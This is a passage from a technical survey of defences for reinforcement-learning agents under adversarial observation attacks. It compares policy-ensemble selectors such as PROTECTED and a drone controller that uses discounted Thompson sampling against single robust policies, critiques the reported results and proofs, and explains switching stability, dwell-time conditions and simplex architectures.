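The bound holds however the attacker changes between episodes, but it only compares PROTECTED with the best single fixed policy. Suppose half of the episodes are clean and half use the strong attack from the payoff table. Policy A averages 50 and policy B averages 60, so the bound is measured against 60. An agent that always matched the policy to the condition would average 80. PROTECTED can therefore meet its bound while averaging 20 points less than perfect switching. The update also adds up rewards from the whole deployment, so after a long period without attacks, a policy that suits a new attack starts with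 a large deficit in total reward.

### Results on four simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested a set of five policies on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, four simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark. The limit on how far the attacker could shift each number in the observation ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the robot. The table compares PROTECTED with WocaR, the single-policy baseline that did best under the strongest attack. WocaR trains a policy to prefer actions whose estimated worst-case return is also high. The random attack is weak. PA-AD is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to push the agent towards harmful actions.

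| Robot | No attack, WocaR | No attack, PROTECTED | Random attack, WocaR | Random attack, PROTECTED | PA-AD, WocaR | PA-AD, PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 3,633 | 3,653 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 6,319 | 4,244 | 6,309 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 5,969 | 6,297 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 5,558 | 5,630 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

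PROTECTED's lead is large on Walker2d in every column and on Ant under PA-AD. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, its lead under PA-AD is much smaller than the standard deviation of its scores, which is about 720 points. Counting two further attacks, PROTECTED beat all three baselines in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was a learned attack on HalfCheetah, where PROTECTED scored 5,089 and WocaR scored 5,365.

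These figures are medians over 21 training runs. WocaR's best runs under PA-AD scored 3,284 on Hopper and 4,579 on HalfCheetah, slightly more than PROTECTED's best runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that worst-case training can find equally robust policies, but less reliably. The table they base this on lists PROTECTED's medians as 4,239 on Walker2d and 4,273 on Ant, lower than in their main table. Both numbers match the scores of WocaR's best runs, so they are probably a copying error.

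Sets of three, five and seven policies did progressively better under PA-AD on all four robots, and three were enough to beat the baselines.

PROTECTED's scores were measured after it had adapted, which took up to 800 episodes. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, object that this is impractical for systems such as self-driving cars, which would adapt only after a catastrophe. The objection is weaker where a bad episode does little damage and many episodes follow.

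To test attacks that vary over time, Liu and colleagues switched the PA-AD attack on and off in the Ant environment. In some runs the attack changed at fixed intervals of 100 to 1,000 episodes, and in others it had a 20% to 80% chance of changing every 50 episodes. PROTECTED accumulated more reward than two single-policy baselines in every case, and its weights shifted as the attack switched on and off. The test didn't compare PROTECTED with the best fixed policy from its own set, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from adapting to the changes.

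None of these attackers timed its changes to exploit the weights. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the set of policies and minimises the return of whichever one copes best, but that attacker uses one fixed strategy. An attacker who waited for the weights to settle and then changed tactics could exploit the delay before the weights shifted again.

### The case for one robust policy

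Adversarial training is meant to make a set of policies unnecessary. In its standard form, an attacker learns to minimise the return of a frozen agent, then the agent trains against the frozen attacker, and these steps repeat. The resulting single policy needs no selector and no reward during deployment. Alternating roughly doubles the number of training steps, and the policy may become too cautious in normal conditions.

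*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate training of the attacker. Since the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, the agent's value function already contains what the attacker would have to learn. The paper's method, VALT, uses this value function to work out harmful observations during training. VALT builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. The table shows scores for plain SAC and one version of VALT on the same four robots, with the same limits on the attacker, as in the PROTECTED experiments.

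| Robot | No attack, plain SAC | No attack, VALT | Worst attack, plain SAC | Worst attack, VALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,199 | 3,228 | 2,979 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 | 5,604 | 337 | 4,981 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 | 5,881 | −51 | 3,584 |
| Ant | 6,583 | 6,719 | −1,953 | 2,757 |

On Walker2d and Ant, robust training greatly improved the worst score with little or no loss in normal conditions, so a separate nominal policy would add almost nothing. On HalfCheetah, the robust policy scored 46% lower than the nominal policy in normal conditions, so an agent that could reliably recognise attacks would do much better using the nominal policy when it isn't under attack.

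Reward-preserving attacks are a more recent attempt to avoid that loss. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) point out that a disturbance that is harmless in open space can make a narrow bridge impossible to cross. An agent that trains against attacks too strong to overcome gets no useful reward to learn from. Their attacker therefore adjusts its strength to the situation, so that the agent can still earn at least the best return possible under the worst attack plus a share α of the gap between that return and the best return without an attack. If those returns are 20 and 100 and α is 0.6, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 68.

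A value network estimates the return for each attack strength, and the program uses these estimates to set the strength during training. On HalfCheetah, α = 0.6 gave the best results. The resulting policy earned a higher return than one trained at random attack strengths, both without an attack and at every strength tested. These results come from one robot, with three training runs per setting and only observation attacks.

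The same experiments also offer some support for switching. Policies trained at a fixed attack strength did well near that strength and poorly at much weaker or stronger ones. Schott and colleagues didn't test a selector that chooses among these policies, so their results don't show whether a single policy trained their way would beat such a set.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found no trade-off between performance with and without an attack when the attack disturbs actions. The method trains a policy with an ordinary critic and another that assumes the most harmful permitted disturbance at every future step. When the two critics' updates to the policy conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each. On HalfCheetah, the policy scored 12,088 without an attack and 3,228 under the strongest attack,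 compared with 9,745 and 2,941 for ordinary training. It also did better in both conditions on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but the strongest attack still cut its score to about a quarter of normal on three of the four robots. These results don't apply directly to PROTECTED, which deals with falsified observations.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) treat robustness as a constraint in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Training gives robustness more weight whenever the estimated loss under attack exceeds a limit, and less weight otherwise. They tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers per robot, many more than earlier studies used. Their most robust policy on HalfCheetah scored 4,983 without an attack and 4,802 under the worst one. On Walker2d the figures were 5,585 and 4,644, and on Hopper 2,617 and 1,487.

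A single policy can keep most of its performance under many attacks, though this depends on the task and on which attacks the designer anticipated. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that coordinates disturbances over time and lowers the scores of even those policies trained adversarially or for smoothness.

### Several filters in front of one policy

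*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) combines several defences but keeps a single policy. Each of a simulated car's observations passes through three filters. One adds a little random noise, one is an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct clean observations), and one uses principal component analysis to keep only the main patterns of variation. The car's policy, which never trained on attacks, acts on the average of the three results. Unlike the voting ensemble in the network contest, which combines the actions of many policies, this design combines corrected observations.

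| Condition | Reward, highway | Collision rate, highway | Reward, merging | Collision rate, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no filter | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Attack, best result of any single filter | 7.15 | 0.24 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Attack, all three filters | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The combination did far better than any single filter, and it needs neither a selector nor rewards during deployment. But Mohan and colleagues tested only one simple attack, which computes its disturbance from the policy without accounting for the filters. They also report no scores for the filters without an attack, so it is unknown how much they reduce performance in normal conditions. Filters of this kind would not help against a mirror attack, because a mirrored position is an ordinary reading.

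### Which comparisons are like for like

Unlike the single policies, adapted PROTECTED uses rewards from deployment. Liu and colleagues removed this difference by applying EXP3 to a set of their three baselines. Under PA-AD, this set scored only 48 to 436 points more than WocaR alone, depending on the robot, and less than PROTECTED on all four robots. Because both sets receive the same information, this comparison suggests that reweighting adds little when the policies have similar weaknesses, and that PROTECTED's lead depends on how it trains its set.

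Belaire and colleagues removed the difference by running PROTECTED without adaptation instead. They compared it with A3B, a single policy trained to avoid actions that would earn much less in the true states an attacker might have disguised as the current observation. The scores are for the PA-AD attack.

| Defence | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3B | 2,580 | 4,931 | 4,478 | 3,205 |
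| PROTECTED without adaptation | 2,210 | 4,480 | 2,331 | 3,103 |
| PROTECTED with adaptation | 2,896 | 5,803 | 4,411 | 4,312 |

Without adaptation, PROTECTED performed worse than A3B on every robot. Both methods had the same information in this comparison, but a set of complementary policies is at a disadvantage if nothing guides the choice among them. Comparing A3B with the best single policy in the set would have been a more demanding test.

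With adaptation, PROTECTED outscored A3B on three of the four robots, but the comparison is uneven. PROTECTED had the benefit of reward feedback, but it probably also faced stronger attackers. Its scores exactly match those of Liu and colleagues, so Belaire and colleagues probably copied them. Those scores were measured against the strongest of 108 attackers, each trained for at least 5 million steps, whereas the attacker A3B faced was trained for only 500 episodes.

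Comparisons across papers are weaker still, even when the robots and the nominal limits on the attacker are the same. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) warns that an attack budget that suits one environment or learning algorithm may not suit another. WocaR's scores under PA-AD show how much results also depend on how each team trains its policies and attackers.

| Source of the WocaR score | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
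|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2,579 | 2,722 | 4,269 | 3,164 |
| Belaire and colleagues | 2,387 | 3,895 | 4,148 | 2,779 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues | 3,039 | 4,376 | 2,643 | 896 |
| Andam and colleagues, with a smoothness penalty | 1,218 | 4,466 | 4,458 | – |
| Andam and colleagues, without the penalty | 727 | 284 | 51 | – |

Under PA-AD attackers trained with PPO, VALT scored 135 points more than adapted PROTECTED on Hopper and 457 more on HalfCheetah, but 335 less on Walker2d and 628 less on Ant. On every robot, WocaR's scores vary between papers by more than the gap between VALT and PROTECTED, so these figures don't show whether PROTECTED's set of policies or VALT's single policy is better.

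## Discounted Thompson sampling for drones under attack

PROTECTED adjusts its selection probabilities only between episodes and never discounts past results. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) presents a drone controller that can change sub-policy at every time step and quickly discounts old results. The drone must reach a destination without coming too close to moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies its observations. In a later revision with a new title, Panda and Guo call the method meta-policy switching.

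In simulation, the controller did better than several single robust policies. But the experiments don't show that switching caused the improvement, and a deployed drone could not calculate the signal that the selector learned from.

### One ordinary sub-policy and four robust ones

The drone observes the positions of its destination and the obstacles relative to itself, as well as the obstacles' velocities. It gets its own position from satellite navigation, so a false position corrupts all the relative positions. Its action is three numbers that control how strongly obstacles repel it, how strongly the destination attracts it, and its heading.

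All five sub-policies learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. The nominal sub-policy trained in the ordinary way. Each of the other four trained together with an adversary that controlled a share α of every action:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{agent}+\alpha\,a_{adv}$$

Suppose α is 0.2, the agent chooses a heading of 10 degrees and the adversary chooses −50. The drone then flies at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 degrees. The four robust sub-policies used α values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

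This training disturbed the drone's actions, but the later tests falsified its observations, so Panda and Guo rely on robustness to one kind of disturbance carrying over to the other. The sub-policies also trained with a single obstacle on a fixed path, while the tests had four obstacles.

### Counting successes and forgetting them

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose success rates are unknown. For each sub-policy, the selector keeps a count S of successes and a count F of failures. It represents its uncertainty about the success rate with a Beta distribution, which assigns probabilities to numbers between 0 and 1. The distribution's two parameters are S and F, each plus a starting value. If both starting values are 1, every success rate is equally likely before there is any evidence, and the expected success rate is

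$$\frac{S+1}{S+F+2}$$

At each step, the selector draws a random number from each sub-policy's distribution and uses the sub-policy with the highest number. A sub-policy with little evidence has a wide distribution, so its number is sometimes the highest and the selector tries it.

Ordinary Thompson sampling gives an old result as much weight as the latest one, which is a problem if the attack has changed since. Discounted Thompson sampling multiplies all the counts by a factor below 1 before adding each new result. Panda and Guo use 0.8. The table shows one sub-policy, A, over four steps.

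| Step | Event | S | F | Expected success rate | Expected rate without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A acts and succeeds | 1 | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | A acts and succeeds | 1.8 | 0 | 74% | 75% |
| 3 | A acts and fails | 1.44 | 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 4 | Another sub-policy acts | 1.15 | 0.8 | 54% | 60% |

At step 3, discounting reduces the count for the two earlier successes from 1.8 to 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, and the new failure adds 1 to F. The expected rate is now 2.44/4.44, or 55%. The failure lowers the estimate more than it would without discounting. At step 4, A's counts shrink although there is no new evidence about A. Its distribution becomes wider, which gives a neglected sub-policy a better chance of another trial.

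### How a change in value becomes a success

In this system, a "success" is decided by a random draw, and its probability depends on how much an attack changes the critics' value estimates. It does not mean that the drone reached its destination or avoided an obstacle.

To find that probability, the program first attacks clean observations itself, using a policy network's gradients to find a harmful change of limited size. For each sub-policy, it then measures the Wasserstein distance between the nominal critic's value estimates on the clean observations and the sub-policy's own estimates on the attacked ones. For two samples of equal size, this distance is the average gap between corresponding values after sorting both samples from lowest to highest.

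Suppose that the nominal critic's estimates on three clean observations are 10, 12 and 14. Under attack, sub-policy A's estimates are 8, 9 and 13, and sub-policy B's are 4, 8 and 9. The distance is (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2 for A and (6 + 4 + 5)/3 = 5 for B. The success probability of sub-policy k is

$$p_k=c\,\frac{d_{min}}{d_k}$$

where d_k is its distance, d_min is the smallest distance of any sub-policy and c is a constant. If c is 0.9, A succeeds with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.9 × 2/5 = 0.36.

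A sub-policy can have a small distance and still fly badly. A value network that ignored its input and always output 12 would have a distance of (2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1.33, smaller than that of either A or B. The distance also includes differences between critics that the attack did not cause. If a robust critic output 8, 10 and 12 on the clean observations because it had learned to account for interference, its distance would be 2 before any attack began.

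It is also unclear why the system needs Thompson sampling. The method is useful when a learner sees the result of only the option it tries. Here the formula for the success probability includes the smallest distance among the sub-policies, so the program has to calculate every sub-policy's distance before it can calculate any probability. It could then pick the sub-policy with the smallest distance. Instead, it turns exact figures into random successes and failures, and the selector has to estimate the figures again from those.

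### What a drone in flight would know

The program can calculate the distance in simulation because it has the clean observation. A drone under a spoofing attack receives only the false position. It could run the attack program on that false reading, but this would measure the drone's sensitivity to a further, artificial disturbance, not the effect of the real attack.

The Wasserstein distance compares whole sets of estimates, so a drone could instead compare its recent estimates with a stored set from clean flights. However, value estimates also depend on the traffic and the distance to the destination, so an unusual flight could look like an attack. The drone could not easily switch to the reward, which PROTECTED uses, because it would have to calculate the reward from the same false position.

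Panda and Guo avoided the problem by preparing the selector before the tests. They calculated success probabilities for attack strengths from 0.5 to 2.5, in steps of 0.5. A strength of 1 lets the attacker shift each observed number by up to one standard deviation. They trained the selector for 800 steps at the first strength before raising it. The sub-policies and their critics also existed before the tests, and nothing in the account of the experiments suggests that the selector received feedback from the attacks under test. The results therefore show how a selector prepared on one kind of attack copes with others. They do not show that it can learn about a new attack in flight.

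*ARMOR* (2026), another defence for drones, uses information about the attack only in training. A teacher network receives this information and learns an internal description of the drone's physical state, and the flight policy trains on that description. A student network then learns to produce the same description from the history of sensor readings alone. In flight, the drone needs neither the clean observation nor a selector.

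### Results under gradient and spoofing attacks

The main tests used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an observation in small steps, each in the direction that most harms the policy, while keeping the total change within a limit. Panda and Guo used 50 steps per observation. They suggest that an attacker without access to the policy network could train a copy of it from drones' unencrypted position broadcasts.

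Panda and Guo report that, over 100 test episodes, the switching controller's average reward was about 50% better than that of existing methods. The controller also produced about 5% more conflict-free paths than a policy trained on attacked observations, and about 10% more than a policy trained with an adversary that sometimes took full control of its actions. The number of conflicts varied less with the policy trained on attacked observations than with the switching controller, but that policy earned a lower reward. They conclude that it avoided obstacles by taking less efficient routes.

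The size of the reward improvement is hard to interpret because the reward appears to consist mainly of penalties, so a 50% improvement could mean that the total penalty halved. The safety differences are small for 100 episodes. If one method had 80 conflict-free paths out of 100 and another had 85, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 paths, as large as the difference.

In addition, the baseline that learned from attacked observations trained at an attack strength of 1.0, while the selector's preparation went up to 2.5. Training that baseline on the stronger attacks might have closed some of the gap.

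The spoofing test added a random bias of between 0.04 and 0.06 to the drone's position at every step. The switching controller stayed close to the best route and earned more reward than the baselines, which Panda and Guo present as evidence of resilience to an attack the system had never encountered. But the attack is very weak if each bias is added to the true position rather than accumulating from step to step. An error of 0.05 is about a thirtieth of the drone's protective radius of 1.5 units, and the route is almost 13 units long.

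#### What the choice of selector contributed

Panda and Guo also tried three other selection methods in place of discounted Thompson sampling. These were Thompson sampling without discounting; epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best average and occasionally picks at random; and upper confidence bound, which favours options with either a good average or little evidence. The choice of method made no significant difference to the reward, but discounted Thompson sampling produced more conflict-free paths at attack strengths of 2.0 and 2.5.

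Forgetting therefore cannot explain the 50% improvement in reward. The sub-policies may be responsible, and one of them might have been enough. According to the system's signal, the sub-policy trained with α = 0.3 had the highest success probability at every strength from 1.5 to 2.5. A selector that followed the signal correctly would have used this sub-policy throughout the tests at 2.0 and 2.5. Panda and Guo don't report how this sub-policy performs alone, so nobody can tell whether the other four helped.

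Random switching might also be useful in itself, because a perturbation tailored to one sub-policy may do less harm when another is acting. A baseline that chooses among the five sub-policies with equal probability would test this explanation and be more informative than another bandit algorithm.

### Short memory and the convergence theorem

Panda and Guo state a theorem that the probability of choosing the best sub-policy approaches 1 while the attack stays the same. This is impossible with a discount of 0.8, because the latest result has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. These weights add up to at most 5, so the selector never has more evidence than five fresh observations would provide, and that evidence is split among all five sub-policies.

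Suppose that one sub-policy has acted for a long time and succeeded every time, while discounting has erased the selector's record of the other four. With starting values of 1, the selector has only a 60% chance of picking the successful sub-policy next. The other 40% remains however long the attack stays the same, because each of the other four can still produce the highest random number. Panda and Guo chose the constant c to leave a 10% chance of picking a sub-policy that is not the best, so this is much more exploration than they intended.

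The proof shows the same problem. Its upper bound on the probability of a wrong choice depends on the discount and on the difference between the success rates, but not on time, so with a fixed discount the bound never shrinks. The selector then keeps making wrong choices at a roughly constant rate, and its regret grows in proportion to time, which is faster than the growth Panda and Guo take from earlier work on discounted sampling. The selector also has no minimum dwell time to prevent it from switching back and forth.

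A discount closer to 1 makes the selector more reliable in steady conditions but slower to react. The table assumes one sub-policy has a perfect record and the selector has no evidence about the other four. The last column gives the number of failures in a row before that sub-policy's expected success rate falls below 50%, the expected rate of an untested one.

| Discount | Observations remembered | Chance of picking the successful sub-policy | Failures needed to overturn its record |
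|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 60% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 84% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 96% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.6% | 693 |

A drone's flight lasts at most 500 steps in these experiments, so a selector with a discount of 0.999 might not react to an attack before the flight ends. With a discount of 0.8, it reacts within a few steps but often abandons a sub-policy that is working. The best discount depends on how often the attack changes.

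A discount of 0.8 looks too low for the paper's training schedule. With 800 steps at a given attack strength, a discount of 0.99 would still give the selector ample time to adapt, and it would then choose much more reliably. The low discount also erases the effect of raising the strength gradually, because after 800 steps a result keeps less than 10⁻⁷⁷ of its original weight. By the end of training, the selector's estimates depend almost entirely on the last 20 or so results, so training only at the highest strength would have prepared it just as well.

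### The proof that attacks improve performance

An antifragile system benefits from disturbance rather than just withstanding it. Panda and Guo define antifragility as improvement over time in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks, and they claim to prove that their controller is antifragile.

The argument starts from an assumption about how the value shift affects the return. Write R₀ for the nominal sub-policy's return without an attack, R(t) for the return of the sub-policy chosen at time t, and d(t) for that sub-policy's Wasserstein distance. The assumption implies

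$$R(t)\;\ge\;R_0-L\,d(t)$$

for some constant L. Panda and Guo argue that d(t) falls as the selector learns. They then differentiate both sides and conclude that R(t) must rise.

This step is invalid because an inequality between two quantities does not determine how fast either one changes. The lower bound on the right could rise from 60 to 80 while the actual return fell from 100 to 90, and the inequality would still hold. The argument also depends on the selector converging on the best sub-policy, which it cannot do with a discount of 0.8.

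Even if the selector did converge, the theorem's conclusion would be wrong. It states that the return keeps rising at a positive rate in the limit, but under a constant attack the return stops rising once the selector has settled on the best available sub-policy. A corrected proof could show at most that the controller recovers after an attack begins, not that an attack makes the drone fly better than it would in normal conditions.

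The regret analysis contains another error. Panda and Guo bound the loss from choosing a sub-policy by L times the difference between its distance and the smallest distance. Their assumption supports only a bound of L times the sum of the two distances. For example, suppose R₀ is 100, L is 1 and two sub-policies both have a distance of 5. The assumption allows one to return 95 and the other 105. Choosing the wrong one could then lose 10 points, but their bound is zero. Minimising the value shift is therefore not equivalent to minimising regret.

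The revised version does not fix the convergence theorem or the proof of improvement. It still sets the discount to 0.8 and differentiates the inequality.

### A companion study with a single policy

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) use a nearly identical simulator but no selector. They start from one robust policy with α = 0.1 and expose it to observation attacks whose strength rises from 2.0 to 5.0. At each stage, they keep the distribution of the critic's one-step prediction errors close to that of the previous stage, to help the policy adapt to stronger attacks without losing what it has already learned. The training took about two and a half hours before deployment and adds no computation in flight.

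Panda and colleagues no longer claim that attacks improve performance. They try to limit how much an unfamiliar attack can reduce it, provided that the attack changes the critic's errors only slightly. This goal is more plausible, but their theory also contains a faulty step. One inequality requires the absolute difference between two rewards to be no greater than a quantity that is never positive, which is impossible unless both are zero.

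In experiments where an attacker added a constant error to the drone's position, the adapted policy reached its destination within 500 steps in 99% to 100% of episodes, compared with 20% to 24% for the best robust baseline. This measure doesn't count conflicts with obstacles. Panda and colleagues also chose the version to deploy from three candidates after evaluating them on the deconfliction task, so its results may look somewhat better than they would on a fresh test. Against a spoofer that made obstacles seem further away, the policy needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust baseline in the median episode.

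An ordinary DDPG policy, trained without robust methods, did better than the robust baselines under the constant position error, though much worse than the adapted policy. Some of those baselines trained against disturbed actions, similar to four of the switching controller's five sub-policies. The nominal sub-policy might therefore be the best of the five under spoofing strong enough to matter, in which case a selector that favoured the robust ones would worsen performance. The baselines that Panda and colleagues name don't appear to include the switching controller, so it is still unknown whether it would beat either the ordinary policy or the adapted one under such an attack.

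## When switching itself makes a system unstable

MLAH's selector became unstable in the grid while every part of the system was still learning. Freezing all the networks would remove that kind of instability, but the physical system can still become unstable because of how the selector alternates between the fixed policies. For example, a drone might swing further and further off course even though either sub-policy alone would have steadied it.

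The risk applies to designs that can switch within an episode, such as MLAH and the drone controller of Panda and Guo, but not to PROTECTED.

### Two stable controllers that diverge together

A standard example by Branicky and colleagues appears in Heemels, De Schutter and colleagues (2010), *Stability analysis and controller synthesis for hybrid dynamical systems*. The state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which the controller should bring to zero. Multiplying the state by one of two matrices gives its rate of change:

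$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&10\\-100&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&100\\-10&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each matrix represents the system under one controller, and both have eigenvalues of about −1 ± 31.6i. Under either controller alone, the state spirals clockwise into the origin. The imaginary part makes it circle the origin about five times a second, and the negative real part reduces its distance from the origin by about 18% with each full turn.

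The spirals are long and thin, like stretched ellipses, so the distance doesn't fall steadily. Under A₂, it grows about threefold as the state moves from the vertical axis to the horizontal one, then shrinks by slightly more over the next quarter turn. Under A₁, the growing and shrinking quarters are swapped.

Suppose the selector uses A₂ in the first and third quadrants, where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and A₁ in the second and fourth. Each controller then acts only while it increases the distance. Starting from (0, 1) under A₂, the state follows

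$$x_1(t)=\sqrt{10}\,e^{-t}\sin(\omega t),\qquad x_2(t)=e^{-t}\cos(\omega t),\qquad \omega=\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$$

The state reaches the horizontal axis after π/(2ω), or about 0.05 seconds, when x₁ is 3.16 × 0.95 = 3.01. The system then switches to A₁, which brings the state to (0, −9.05). After a full turn, which takes 0.2 seconds, the distance from the origin has grown from 1 to 82.

Swapping the two assignments makes the distance shrink instead, to about 30% of its previous value with every quarter turn, much faster than under either controller alone. The controllers and the switching frequency are the same in both cases, and only the choice of which controller acts in which quadrant differs.

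### Lyapunov functions and average dwell time

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, similar to an energy, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system takes under a given controller. If one such function works for all the controllers, the selector can switch between them at any time without making the system unstable. Branicky's pair cannot have a common Lyapunov function, because one way of switching makes the state diverge.

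Each controller can still have a function of its own. For this pair, suitable choices are

$$V_1=10x_1^2+x_2^2,\qquad V_2=x_1^2+10x_2^2$$

Each function falls at a rate of 2 per second while its own controller acts. On the horizontal axis, however, V₁ is ten times V₂, so switching there from A₂ to A₁ multiplies the measured energy by ten. The next quarter turn is so short that it removes less than 10% of this energy. The energy therefore grows about ninefold between switches, and the distance grows about threefold, because the energy depends on the square of the distance.

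Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, attribute this type of divergence to a failure to absorb the energy that frequent switching adds. Waiting longer between switches gives the active controller time to absorb it. A fixed dwell time imposes a minimum wait after every switch, but Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), proved that the wait only needs to be long enough on average. In any interval of length T, the number of switches N must satisfy

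$$N\;\le\;N_0+\frac{T}{\tau}$$

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, allows occasional bursts of switching. With τ = 3 seconds and N₀ = 4, the selector may switch up to 14 times in 30 seconds, and several of those switches may come close together.

Heemels and colleagues give an explicit condition that guarantees stability:

$$\tau>\frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda}$$

Here λ is the minimum rate at which each Lyapunov function decays while its own controller is active, and μ is the largest factor by which one function can exceed another in the same state. (Hespanha and Morse write the decay rate as 2λ₀, so their λ₀ is half of this λ.) If μ is 4 and λ is 0.5 per second, the average time between switches must exceed (ln 4)/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. In that time the energy falls to a quarter of its value, which cancels a fourfold jump. With switches every 4 seconds, the energy falls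 to at most 54% of its earlier value per switch, but with switches every 2 seconds it could grow by up to 47%.

For Branicky's pair, μ is 10 and λ is 2, so the condition requires more than 1.15 seconds between switches. The diverging system switches about 23 times as often as the condition allows. But the system with the swapped assignments switches just as often and converges, so breaking the condition does not prove that a system is unstable.

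### Hysteresis

Chattering can occur when a selector uses a single threshold and both controllers push the state towards it. For example, in the thermostat model that Heemels and colleagues use, the room temperature moves towards 30 degrees with the heating on and towards 10 degrees with it off. If the heating switched at exactly 20 degrees, an ideal thermostat would switch infinitely fast.

Hysteresis separates the two thresholds, so the heating goes off at 21 degrees and comes on again at 19. Moving from one threshold to the other takes ln(11/9), or about 0.2, of the model's time units. The width of the band sets this dwell time, so narrowing the band to between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees makes the thermostat switch ten times as often.

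Hysteresis also works when the selector compares scores. Hespanha and Morse give each controller an error score that emphasises recent errors. The selector switches to another controller only if that controller's score, multiplied by 1 + h, is no higher than the current controller's. With h = 0.5, the new controller's score has to be at least a third lower. Hespanha and Morse proved that in a linear system, a suitable margin keeps switching slow enough on average, even with bounded noise and disturbances. Penalising switches during training also discourages frequent switching, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum dwell time.

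Slow switching is also risky. Hespanha and Morse note that if every controller in a nonlinear system must stay active for a fixed time, the state can grow to infinity before that time is over.

### Why the guarantees rarely cover neural sub-policies

To use the dwell-time condition, a designer needs values of μ and λ that hold in every relevant state. For linear systems with known matrices, standard software can search for suitable Lyapunov functions. The search is harder for a neural sub-policy, which is a nonlinear function with many weights, and the designer may have only a simulator of the system it controls. Simulations can show that the energy falls along many paths, but the proof has to cover all of them. Some tasks, such as keeping a robot running or defending a network, also lack the resting state that the theory assumes.

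The condition assumes that every controller is stable on its own, and falsified observations can violate this more basic requirement. For example, suppose a system's state is a single number x that changes at the rate x + u, where u is the control. The nominal sub-policy sets u to −2 times its reading. With a true reading, x changes at the rate −x and decays to zero. Under a mirror attack the reading is −x, so the control becomes +2x, and x grows at the rate 3x.

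An adversary-aware sub-policy that sets u to +2 times its reading makes x decay during the attack. After a false alarm, however, it makes x grow at the rate 3x. If the selector is wrong for a share e of the time, the logarithm of the distance grows at an average rate of

$$3e-(1-e)=4e-1$$

The system diverges if the selector is wrong more than a quarter of the time, and switching more slowly does not help. Lin and Antsaklis warn in general terms that staying too long with an unstable subsystem, for instance after a sensor fault, may cause instability.

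In this example, a long dwell time helps the attacker. If the selector must keep each choice for 2.8 seconds, an attack that begins just after it chooses the nominal sub-policy makes x grow more than 4,000-fold before the selector can respond.

If the selector switches freely, the attacker could instead provoke chattering. Short disturbances near the switching threshold might be enough, without a sustained false reading, because the switches themselves cause the damage. To copy Branicky's example, the attacker would need some knowledge of how the selector switches and how the system moves, so as to time the switches to the motion. Less precise timing could still keep either sub-policy from completing a manoeuvre. Panda and Guo's drone controller looks especially vulnerable, because its short memory already makes it switch often.

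One compromise is for the selector to switch to a safe policy at the first sign of danger but require stronger evidence before switching back.

### The Neural Simplex Architecture

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses such an asymmetric rule. It doesn't need a Lyapunov function because it guarantees safety instead of stability. The system never enters a forbidden state, such as a collision, but it may fail to reach its target.

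Phan and colleagues' design extends the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally developed to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A monitor lets an untrusted, high-performance controller act while that is safe and otherwise hands control to a simple, safe one. In the original version, the safe controller keeps control until a person re-enables the untrusted one. Phan and colleagues' version switches back automatically and retrains the untrusted controller, a neural network, while the safe one is acting.

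#### The switching conditions

The safe controller can protect the system only if it takes over in certain states, which form its recoverable region. At each step, the monitor checks whether the neural controller's proposed action could put the next state outside this region. If it could, the safe controller takes over before the action happens.

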